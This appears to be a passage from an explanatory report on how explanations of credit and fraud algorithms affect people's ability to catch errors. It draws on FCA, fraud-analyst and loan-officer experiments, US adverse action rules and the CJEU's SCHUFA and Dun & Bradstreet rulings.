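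Applicants also needed a valid reason for their challenge, since the message said the lender would otherwise not reconsider. Participants who challenged a decision chose a reason from a list. Of those who challenged the data error, 69% in the data overview group correctly said that the lender had entered their information wrongly, compared with 78% to 80% in the other groups. Multiplying the share who challenged a decision by the share of those who chose a correct reason gives the proportion of each group who could have made a valid complaint. For the data error, this was about 64% with the overview and 73% to 76% with the other messages, a larger gap than in the table. For the ignored income, it was about 31% with the overview and 14% to 17% with the others.

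### One debt collection account against £180,000

The first logic error shows how a fuller explanation can make people worse at judging a decision. Everyone saw the profile of an applicant who earned £180,000 a year, had no late payments, had paid off all of their credit and was using 11% of their limit. The only bad sign in the profile was one debt collection account.

The data overview repeated the applicant's details in the lender's message and showed the income beside the average for past applicants, £43,166. A reader would find one bad sign among several very good ones and might well wonder why the lender had rejected the application.

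The combination with rule contained a single line of data, labelled the most important information, which showed one debt collection account compared with an average of 0.10. The rule below it was to reject applications with more than 0.5 such accounts, so the algorithm had followed its rule. A reader who checked only this would accept the decision. Of those who saw the combination with rule, 41% failed to challenge the decision, compared with 23% of those who saw the overview.

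Anyone could see the flaw from the rule, which did not mention income. Even the key inputs message listed only one fact as the information the algorithm had considered. But few participants could have been as sure how to weigh one debt collection account against a large income as the pneumonia doctors were about asthma.

Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants ask the model a limited number of "what if" questions. The applicant with £180,000 could ask about an income of £20,000 or £500,000 and would learn that the answer was the same each time. That would reveal the flaw more directly than the rule did. But the applicant has to think of asking about income, so Huang and Grote also propose case workers who know the field and can suggest questions. This would cost much more than an automatic message.

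### More satisfied with the explanation

After the five decisions, participants answered questions about the algorithm and the information they had received. The table shows some of their answers alongside the number of errors they caught.

| | Data overview | Key inputs | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors caught (of 3) | 2.21 | 2.07 | 2.03 | 1.83 |
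| Knew which change would most help an applicant | 67.5% | 86.2% | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Felt they had enough information | 62.4% | 74.1% | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 76.5% |

The more the messages revealed about the algorithm's logic, the more people felt they had enough information and the fewer errors they caught. Confusion alone does not explain this, because participants who saw the key inputs were much better at saying which change would most help an applicant. As with the apartment prices, understanding the model did not make people better at noticing when it was wrong.

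The confidence result is weaker than Belton and colleagues make it sound. They describe it as confidence in one's ability to judge or challenge the algorithm's decisions, but they asked people how confident they would feel about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Someone could truthfully report such confidence and still miss most of the bad decisions because they seemed right. The answers show that people felt better equipped to argue with the lender, but not that they overestimated how many errors they had found.

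Seeing the exact rule also seems to have misled people about who makes the decision. All the messages explained that the algorithm only helps the lender's staff find risky applications. When asked to choose the best description of the process, 45.8% of the data overview group chose correctly, compared with 33.9% of those who saw the rule. The rule ended with an instruction to accept or reject the application, which may have made the process look fully automatic.

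### Two hypotheses about the split result

Belton and colleagues suggest that errors are harder to notice when there is more information to review. For the applicant with the nonexistent debt collection account, the overview listed six facts and the other messages listed one, so the false entry stood out more in the shorter messages. They add that this advantage might disappear or reverse if the algorithm used many facts, because the key inputs message would then be long too.

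Their other hypothesis is that explaining the algorithm's logic prompts people to check whether it followed its rule, when they should be asking whether the rule is sound. People may defer to the algorithm on what the rule should be and think their role is only to judge whether it was followed.

The amount of information cannot explain the results for the logic errors, where the message with the most facts did best. The second hypothesis fits these results, and the best evidence for it comes from comparing the combination with and without the rule, since those two messages were otherwise identical. Adding the rule lowered the share of people who challenged the £180,000 decision by 12 percentage points. The rule for the applicant with £280,000 was much longer, with four conditions, but lowered the share by only 5 points. Fewer people had caught that error without the rule, so the proportional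 losses were similar, at about 17% and 14%. By either measure, the longer rule did no more harm than the short one, which would be odd if the problem were too much to read.

The overview may also have succeeded because it was the only message that listed facts the algorithm had not used. The combination, despite its name, left these out. The overview also included a warning that the algorithm did not always use all the information shown, which nearly told people what kind of error to look for. People may have needed a reminder of what the algorithm had left out more than protection from its logic. This would not explain the harm from adding the rule, but it could explain much of the gap between the overview and the key inputs.

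Belton and colleagues did not design the experiment to find out why the explanations had these effects. Further experiments could separate their two hypotheses by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | If more information hides errors | If people only check that the algorithm followed its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add irrelevant facts to the message | People catch fewer errors of both kinds | Little changes |
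| Show the rule by itself, without the table | People catch more errors | People still miss flawed logic |
| Ask whether the rule is sensible before asking for a verdict | Little changes | People catch more flawed logic |

A message that listed all six facts and marked the ones the algorithm had ignored would test whether the omissions were to blame.

Lenders could also give a reason for the rule. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan applications, 12 participants found rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, but 12 complained that the rules came without reasoning. A reason, such as evidence that people with one debt collection account often miss later payments, would give applicants something to judge, but it could also make a bad rule more persuasive.

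### Invented applicants and a simplified algorithm

Real lenders consider more than the risk of a missed payment, and Belton and colleagues warn that their algorithm and messages may not resemble any lender's. The applicants were fictional, so the researchers could not observe whether they paid and counted a decision as wrong if it disagreed with their own prediction.

The case with the £280,000 income is doubtful, because a cautious lender might reasonably refuse an applicant who had made a late payment, had paid off only 2% of their credit and was using 80% of their limit. The key inputs message showed all three warning signs, so some of the people who accepted the decision may have been well informed rather than misled. The £180,000 case is clearer, and the explanations had the same effect there. Still, the contrast between data errors and logic errors is based on one data error and two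 logic errors.

No group judged the decisions without an explanation, because Belton and colleagues thought they would learn little from asking people whether a decision was right without telling them anything about how the lender had made it. The study therefore shows only that people did better with the data overview than with the other messages. Participants could see the applicant's income in the profile, so a refusal with no explanation might have led just as many of them to challenge the logic errors. It could not have revealed the data error, because participants would not have seen the record that contained it.

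Real applicants want the card, so they may challenge correct refusals more often than the participants, who were paid for accuracy. But participants had more reason than real applicants to suspect a mistake, because they knew that errors were possible and, after their first challenge, saw a list of the types of error they might find.

Four of the six researchers worked at the FCA and two at the University of Warwick, but they do not speak for the regulator, and their findings set no expectations for firms. The FCA gave its own view in *AI in financial services* (October 2026), a collection of good and poor practice. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the collection raises concerns about firms that give technical explanations consumers cannot understand, or that explain how a model works without showing that it produces good outcomes.

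The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA also criticised firms for assuming AI outputs were clear without testing them. As a better example, the FCA described a firm that used AI to improve its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on consumers, who considered it clearer. That test would not be enough for an explanation of a credit decision, because in Belton and colleagues' experiment the message with the rule satisfied the most people, but those who read it caught the fewest errors.

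## Fraud analysts and loan officers working with explanations

Fraud analysts and loan officers judge algorithms' decisions as part of their jobs, while few loan applicants have any practice at it. Analysts review card payments that a model flags as suspicious, and loan officers compare a model's assessment of a borrower with their own. Explanations ought to be more useful to them than to applicants, because they know the business and have seen many similar cases. Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts tested this, and their published conclusions look very different.

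### Payments the model could not settle

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) used past payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model scores each payment's risk from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments that score below 500 and rejects those above 617, so analysts mostly see cases where the model is unsure.

The analysts, all experienced users of the system, reviewed 1,300 payments, and the researchers knew which were fraudulent. For the first 200, the analysts saw only the payment's details, such as the shipping address and the time since the customer's last payment. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the other 900, they also saw the six facts that had influenced the score most. Facts that had raised the score were shown in red, and those that had lowered it in green. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method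 for models built from decision trees, each supplied the explanations for 300 of these payments.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
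| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

With the score alone, analysts worked faster but were only slightly more accurate than chance. Adding explanations seems to have restored more than half of the lost accuracy, mainly because analysts blocked fewer legitimate payments. They still caught fewer frauds than they had without the model.

Jesus and colleagues called a result significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time. By that lenient standard, the drop in accuracy with the score was significant, but the gains from explanations were not. When the three explanation groups are pooled, their accuracy is about 7 points higher than with the score alone. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Explanations may therefore improve accuracy, but the benefit is uncertain.

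Explanations may also have made the analysts more consistent, which matters to customers because the decision on a payment should not depend on who reviews it. On payments that all three analysts reviewed, any two of them agreed 77% of the time with the payment details only, 63% with the score and 85% with LIME explanations. But these percentages appear to come from only 10 to 13 shared payments per group, so a few unusual payments could have produced the differences.

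### Restoring the usual fraud rate

Half of the payments in this experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the analysts normally review. The analysts still approved about three-quarters or more of the payments in the experiment, perhaps because they expected most customers to be honest.

The fraud rate alone can change which group is most accurate. Suppose the analysts had caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of legitimate payments, but only 15% of payments had been fraudulent. Their accuracy would have been about 77% with only the details, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with the score and an explanation. All three explanation groups would have overtaken the group that saw only the details.

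Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They restored the 15% fraud rate and let analysts escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also raised the number of payments to 500 per group and added two groups that received worthless explanations. One group saw facts picked at random, and the other saw irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

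### Counting dollars instead of mistakes

Accuracy treats every mistake alike, but the retailer loses more from missing an expensive fraud than from briefly annoying a customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used a measure they call Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

PDR = [(β + δλ) × B + α × F] ÷ [(1 + λ) × L]

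B is the total value of legitimate payments that analysts blocked, F is the total value of frauds they let through, and L is the total value of all the legitimate payments. The other letters stand for the retailer's costs and prospects:

- β is the chance that a blocked customer gives up on the purchase (0.5).
- λ is what the customer will spend in future, as a multiple of this payment (3).
- δ is the chance that the retailer loses that future spending as well (0.1).
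- α is the cost of a missed fraud, as a multiple of the payment (3). It covers the lost goods, card processors' charges and the risk of attracting more fraudsters.

With these values, the formula becomes (0.8 × B + 3 × F) ÷ (4 × L).

Suppose two analysts review the same 20 payments of $100, three of which are fraudulent. L is $1,700, so perfect decisions would be worth $6,800. Anna lets one fraud through and gets everything else right. Her accuracy is 95%, and her mistake costs the retailer $300, a PDR of 4.4%. Ben catches all three frauds but blocks three honest customers. His accuracy is lower, at 85%, but his mistakes cost the retailer less, at $240, a PDR of 3.5%. If the fraud Anna missed had been worth $400, her PDR would have been 17.6%.

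The values of α, β, δ and λ are estimates based on sales data and conversations with the analysts. The analysts said that managers change their priorities depending on the client and the season, for example around Black Friday. PDR is a reasonable way to count the retailer's losses, but a different α could change the ranking of the groups.

### What the second experiment found

| What analysts saw | PDR | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Payments escalated | Seconds per payment |
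|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| Score and random facts | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
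| Score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points because analysts blocked fewer legitimate payments, but PDR hardly changed because they missed as many frauds as before. They also saved about 28 seconds per payment. Amarasinghe and colleagues added 600 seconds for every escalated payment to represent the senior colleague's time, so the drop in escalations could account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

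Explanations did not significantly improve PDR or accuracy over the score alone, and they slowed the analysts down by 6 to 16 seconds. Random and irrelevant facts did about as well as genuine explanations. Analysts using LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest PDR of the seven groups, as in the example of Anna and Ben, but the differences were not significant.

Worryingly, analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score but about 39% with any of the genuine explanations. Each group contained only about 75 frauds, so the gap amounts to roughly eight frauds and could be chance. But analysts also rejected significantly fewer payments when they saw explanations, which is consistent with the gap. If explanations made them more willing to approve payments, honest customers would have benefited, but more fraud would have gone through.

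Analysts were still more confident with LIME explanations. They said they were sure of their decision for 36% of payments, compared with 24% with the score alone, even though the LIME group had the largest losses. Analysts rated the information much lower when the explanations were random or irrelevant, but their decisions were about as good as with genuine explanations. The clinicians who chose insulin doses seem to have been more influenced by false explanations, which suggests that the analysts often relied on the payment details instead.

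### How far the two experiments disagree

Jesus and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues incorrectly write that the 2021 paper found a significant gain, and they call their own conclusion drastically different. Neither experiment shows that explanations improve these analysts' decisions.

The results differ more for the score, which lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in the later experiment. The fraud rate alone cannot explain this, because the 2021 analysts would still have done worse with the score at a 15% rate. Chance may have contributed, since the first experiment had only 200 payments in each of the relevant groups. The option to escalate may also have helped, because it gave analysts an alternative to guessing.

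Both experiments had too few analysts to show how others would respond, and adding more payments would not fix this. The second collected 3,500 decisions, but from only three people. The researchers also could not assign different analysts to different groups. Everyone saw the payment details first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice could account for some of the speed gained with the score. This order makes the slowdown with explanations more convincing, since analysts should have been getting faster by then.

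In interviews afterwards, one analyst said that explanations could point to data worth a closer look. Another ignored them once they stopped making sense. A third checked them carefully and expected to get faster as trust grew. The analysts may have done some of this checking more thoroughly than they would at work, where they have many more payments to review. They also get regular feedback there on the cases they got wrong, but received none in the experiment.

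The analysts wanted to see how accurate similar past explanations had been and whether the reasons matched their team's usual practice. One asked for all the important facts in a single window, to avoid scrolling.

### Asking for the prediction but not the reasons

The fraud analysts could not choose whether explanations appeared on their screens, but Chan (2026) gave participants that choice in *Preference for Explainable AI*. They acted as loan officers for a private American lender, and their decisions could determine what happened to real $10,000 loans. Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that Chan recruited the 2,512 participants online, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about professionals.

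Each participant compared two unemployed borrowers. The AI estimated one borrower's default risk at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. Participants could follow its recommendation and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both. According to Altiorem's summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed $0.50 bonus, while others could earn $1.00 if the loan was repaid.

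Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), describes several explanations. One described in general terms how a neural network predicts risk. Another added a SHAP breakdown of the borrower's finances, and the fullest also showed how race and gender had affected the prediction.

More participants overrode the AI when the explanation revealed that it penalised non-white or female borrowers. Altiorem puts the increase at 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. Roughly three-quarters still followed the AI. The effect remained after Chan accounted for participants' own repayment forecasts, so those who overrode the AI do not seem to have thought its prediction was wrong. They apparently objected to how it had reached a profitable recommendation, which makes the result more relevant to accountability than to error detection.

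*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, found that many participants preferred not to see explanations. About 80% asked for the risk scores, but only about 45% asked for an explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to ask for the score, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. This 8.8-point gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details about the borrowers replaced race and gender, and it also shrank when the explanation was presented as purely financial.

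Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Someone who profits from following the AI can do so with a clearer conscience if they don't know that it discriminates. The pattern supports this interpretation, because people who merely disliked extra reading would have skipped the harmless explanations just as often. But the incentive explains only part of the avoidance, since many people with a fixed bonus skipped the explanation too. A $1 bonus is also hard to compare with the pressures on a real loan officer, who may have much more to gain from profitable loans but also has a job to lose.

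Offering explanations on request is a weak safeguard if the people who decide whether to open them have the most reason to avoid them. Altiorem suggests requiring explanations in some cases or giving auditors access to them. An auditor whose pay does not depend on repayment has less reason to avoid an explanation, and could act as the forum that accountability requires. Other participants in the experiment also disapproved of avoiding explanations. They could give up a little of their own money to reduce someone else's bonus, and they imposed heavier penalties on people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered.

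A second experiment removed the moral conflict, and people still undervalued explanations. An AI had labelled a borrower high-risk, and participants had to predict whether the borrower would repay. The borrower had been out of work for two years, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason for the label. They then learned that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate.

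This reduced the amount participants would pay for the explanation by 25.6%, although it should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap was the reason for the label, the AI had probably misread a period of study as a bad sign, and participants could discount its warning. Otherwise, they should take the warning seriously. The amount they would pay rose by 23.7% only when Chan walked them through this reasoning.

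Simpler information can sometimes help people combine their own knowledge with an algorithm's advice. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which people tended to give an algorithm's advice the same weight whether or not they had important information that the algorithm lacked. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used helped them judge when to depart from its advice. The data overview in the FCA's experiment seems to have helped lay applicants similarly.

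### Loan officers who overrode the right cases

A field experiment in lending had better results. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, a 2026 interview with the researcher Tian Lu, reports that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations. The underlying paper, *The Power of Disagreement* by Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), describes a more specific test than telling officers to be sceptical. The researchers varied how much information the officers had about an applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's explanations.

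Officers and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four combinations. Most of the algorithm's recommendations were right, so the improvement came from the few cases where officers corrected a mistake. Lu says that when officers saw the reasons, their disagreements were more often justified but not much more frequent. Decisions got worse when officers disagreed too much.

Self-contradiction helped officers choose the right cases. The researchers use this term for when an algorithm's reasons do not fit together or do not fit the case. In an invented example, an algorithm recommends rejecting an applicant but lists a steady income and several repaid loans among its main reasons. Seeing those reasons gives an officer grounds to overrule the recommendation, while an officer who sees only the recommendation has to guess whether it is based on important information.

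This is error detection of the kind that supporters of explanations hope for, and not just greater acceptance of the algorithm's advice.

Lu uses "fairer" to mean that officers wrongly rejected fewer creditworthy applicants without approving significantly more applicants who later defaulted. He gives no figures in the interview, and wrongful rejections are hard to count because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay.

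A related field experiment does come with figures. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, worked with a large Asian microloan company, which lends small sums. Loan officers saw either about 12 facts about each applicant, such as income and payment history, or about 70, which included online shopping, phone use and visits to places such as cinemas and hospitals. Arizona State University's *Better together* (2025) gives these default rates:

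| Who decided | Loans that defaulted |
|---|---|
| Company's previous process, before AI | 12.8% |
| Loan officers with about 70 facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone with about 70 facts | 5.2% |
| Loan officers with about 70 facts, the AI's advice and its reasons | 3.1% |

In 1,000 loans, that would mean 31 defaults instead of the AI's 52. But the default rate doesn't count creditworthy applicants the lender rejected, so a low rate can also result from excessive caution.

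Lu and Zhang found that officers improved on the AI only when they had both the longer list of facts and the explanations. In *The Power of Disagreement*, officers improved on the algorithm in every combination, even without seeing its reasons. The two papers' results therefore differ on whether people need explanations to add anything to a good algorithm, although explanations were useful in both.

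The longer list's benefit is surprising because extra information seemed to distract people in other experiments. Lu and Zhang suggest that the longer list made officers think harder, and that seeing an unfamiliar fact among the AI's reasons led them to reconsider other facts the AI had overlooked. Professional loan officers may also cope better with 70 facts than members of the public would.

One plausible reason why loan officers benefited and fraud analysts did not is that the analysts saw mostly payments with middling scores. An explanation of such a score often lists some evidence for fraud and some against it, which is unsurprising for an uncertain prediction. A contradiction is easier to notice when the algorithm makes a clear recommendation. Neither study tested this, and it is equally possible that three analysts were too few to reveal a benefit.

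The lending AI also favoured men because it relied heavily on data about online gaming, which is more common among them. When officers saw the AI's reasons, they reconsidered more of its recommendations, and the gender gap shrank. Chan's participants also acted on evidence of bias when they saw it, but he let many of them choose whether to see it.

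## The duty to explain a refused loan

Many participants in Chan's experiment avoided learning why an AI had rated a borrower as risky. Real lenders have less choice, because American and European laws often require them to tell applicants why they refused a loan. A lender that gives no reasons, or false ones, breaks the law, and regulators and courts can act against it.

### Specific reasons under American law

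The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and amendments in 1976 required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces this requirement to two aims. Congress thought lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. It also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so they could improve their finances or correct errors in their records.

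A lender gives its reasons for refusing a loan in a letter called an adverse action notice. "Adverse action" also covers worse terms on an existing account and a refusal to raise a credit limit (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*). Within 30 days of receiving a complete application, the lender must tell the applicant its decision and either state its reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them.

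The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Part of its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to disclose their principal reasons for refusing a loan, and these must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The rules set no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

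A lender must give specific reasons for refusing a loan. A lender that refuses someone because of unpaid debts on a credit report must mention the debts, not just the report. A lender using a standard form cannot simply tick the nearest option. In an example from Appendix C of Regulation B, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

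If a model and a loan officer both assess an application, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. But if a middling score sends the application to an officer who then refuses it, the lender must give reasons from both stages.

The rules do not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. An applicant whose notice lists "use of available credit" may guess that the balance was too high, but will not learn what level the lender would have accepted.

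### Complex models after the CFPB withdrew its guidance

Regulation B makes no exception for models that are hard to explain, as the CFPB made clear in circulars in 2022 and 2023. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the agency applied the duty to explain refusals even to "black-box" models that lenders may not understand well enough to comply. The lawyers writing there complained that the CFPB had shown "overt suspicion towards AI and machine learning".

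On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts it among 67 documents withdrawn that day and advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using them in court. The CFPB has also withdrawn the 2023 circular.

Lenders must still give accurate reasons for refusing a loan, because that duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. They no longer have a plain statement that complexity does not excuse them from it, but they would struggle to argue that it does, because the rules require them to disclose the factors "actually scored".

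National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the CFPB restated the duty in Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. This may be a mistaken reference to the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which covered the same subject. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, from November 2026, lists the agency's recent changes but mentions no new circular.

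### One refusal, two sets of reasons

A lender that uses a complex model must still identify which factors were the principal reasons for refusing a loan. The CFPB accepts several methods for scoring systems. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another uses the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The CFPB also accepts other methods if they produce results substantially similar to those of either method.

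In a complex model, a factor may have no fixed number of points, because its effect depends on the other factors. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo therefore adapted the sharing rule behind SHAP. Their method compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant, real or invented, whom the model would approve. It swaps the refused applicant's details into the reference applicant's record one factor at a time and, like SHAP, averages each factor's effect on predicted risk over all possible orders.

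The method works with any approved reference, so someone must choose one. Nair and colleagues list several options, including an applicant with near-ideal values for everything, one with typical values, and the profile closest to the refused applicant's that the model would approve.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, show how much the choice of comparison group can matter. They simulated credit records, trained a model on them and had it refuse the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then explained each refusal twice, each time using a different group of 50 applicants who had only just passed. They drew one group at random and picked the other for its similarity to the refused applicant, as measured by the model.

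One refused applicant had a credit history of more than 24 years and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit, but had recently fallen at least 90 days behind on an account. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the gap in predicted risk, measured in log-odds. A contribution of +1 multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7, and a negative contribution lowers them.

| Factor | Compared with random group | Compared with similar group |
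|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit, such as cards | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The applicant, the model and the decision are the same in both cases, but a notice with two reasons would list late payments and length of credit history in the first, and revolving credit and late payments in the second.

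People in the random group also used 53% of their credit limits on average, so the applicant's card use did not stand out. But only 54% of them had ever paid late, which made the applicant's late payments look bad. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but their average card use was only 27%, so card use became the main difference.

Sudjianto and Burakov built their simulation so that a short credit history lowers the risk for people who use a lot of their credit. A 24-year history may seem an absurd reason to refuse someone, but it correctly describes the model, though it is not evidence that long histories are bad in real lending.

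This applicant was chosen because the change was especially large. Still, switching comparison groups changed the top reason for 32% of refused applicants, while replacing the trained model with the simulation's true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the reasons more than the model's errors did. The share could differ for a real lender.

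*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues for a reference near the cut-off, since a notice should show applicants where they fell short of approval. That is a good reason to reject the reference in Nair and colleagues' own illustration, which set every input to a favourable value, at the 75th percentile. But it is no reason to prefer either of Sudjianto and Burakov's two groups, because both were near the cut-off. The random group is closer to the CFPB's first method, which averages over everyone who just passed.

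### What the applicant can check

With either notice, the applicant can check whether the late payment happened. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose that they relied on outside information such as a credit report, so the applicant knows where to look. But the notice does not have to include the comparison group, how much each factor counted or whether a lower card balance would have changed the decision.

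A notice may also omit the entry that is wrong. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives a hypothetical example in which a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Nair and colleagues' method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications and omits both credit history and card use.

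Suppose the card balance in the credit file is wrong. Correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. The applicant could still find the mistake by reading the whole credit report.

Lenders could rank factors by how much the score would improve if each were corrected alone. That would fix this example but cause problems in others. If either of two bad entries is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one doesn't change the score, so the ranking would leave out both. Lenders could avoid having to choose by sending applicants all the data the model used. In the FCA's experiment, a similar overview helped people most in challenging flawed logic.

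Disputing the lender's reasoning is harder. An applicant might object that one late payment should not outweigh 24 years of credit history, but the American notice rules do not require the lender to reconsider. European law gives some applicants the right to have the decision reconsidered.

### A score can be a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People subject to such decisions are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

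In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

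The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation. The bureau would not owe them one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally does not know how the bureau calculated it. The judgment prevents this when the score largely determines the outcome, but it helps applicants less when the bank treats the score as one consideration among many.

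### Why a formula is not an explanation

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the bureau later gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good. The bureau explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

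In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the bureau had not given a proper explanation. The bureau provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had already done enough. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert recommended that the bureau disclose her data, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned her for each factor. To let her check the answer, the bureau would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated for other people in the six months before and after hers.

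In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to understand the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, including which data the credit bureau had used. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step was enough. The bureau still had to explain the calculation, however complex it was. It also had to explain why the actual result differed from the one it had given her.

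The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, a bureau could tell someone that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could then check her address history and argue that moving house has little to do with paying a phone bill. A formula with dozens of terms would contain the same information, but few people could work it out. In the FCA's experiment, people who saw the exact lending rule caught the fewest errors, which supports the judges' caution.

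A concise explanation might omit an incorrect entry, as an American notice can, but the GDPR gives people a separate right to see their personal data and check that it is correct.

Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that a full explanation would expose trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

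This is a sensible compromise, because someone independent can test the company's claim even if the applicant never sees the formula. But it can be slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK won in Austria, and her case then had to return to the court in Vienna.

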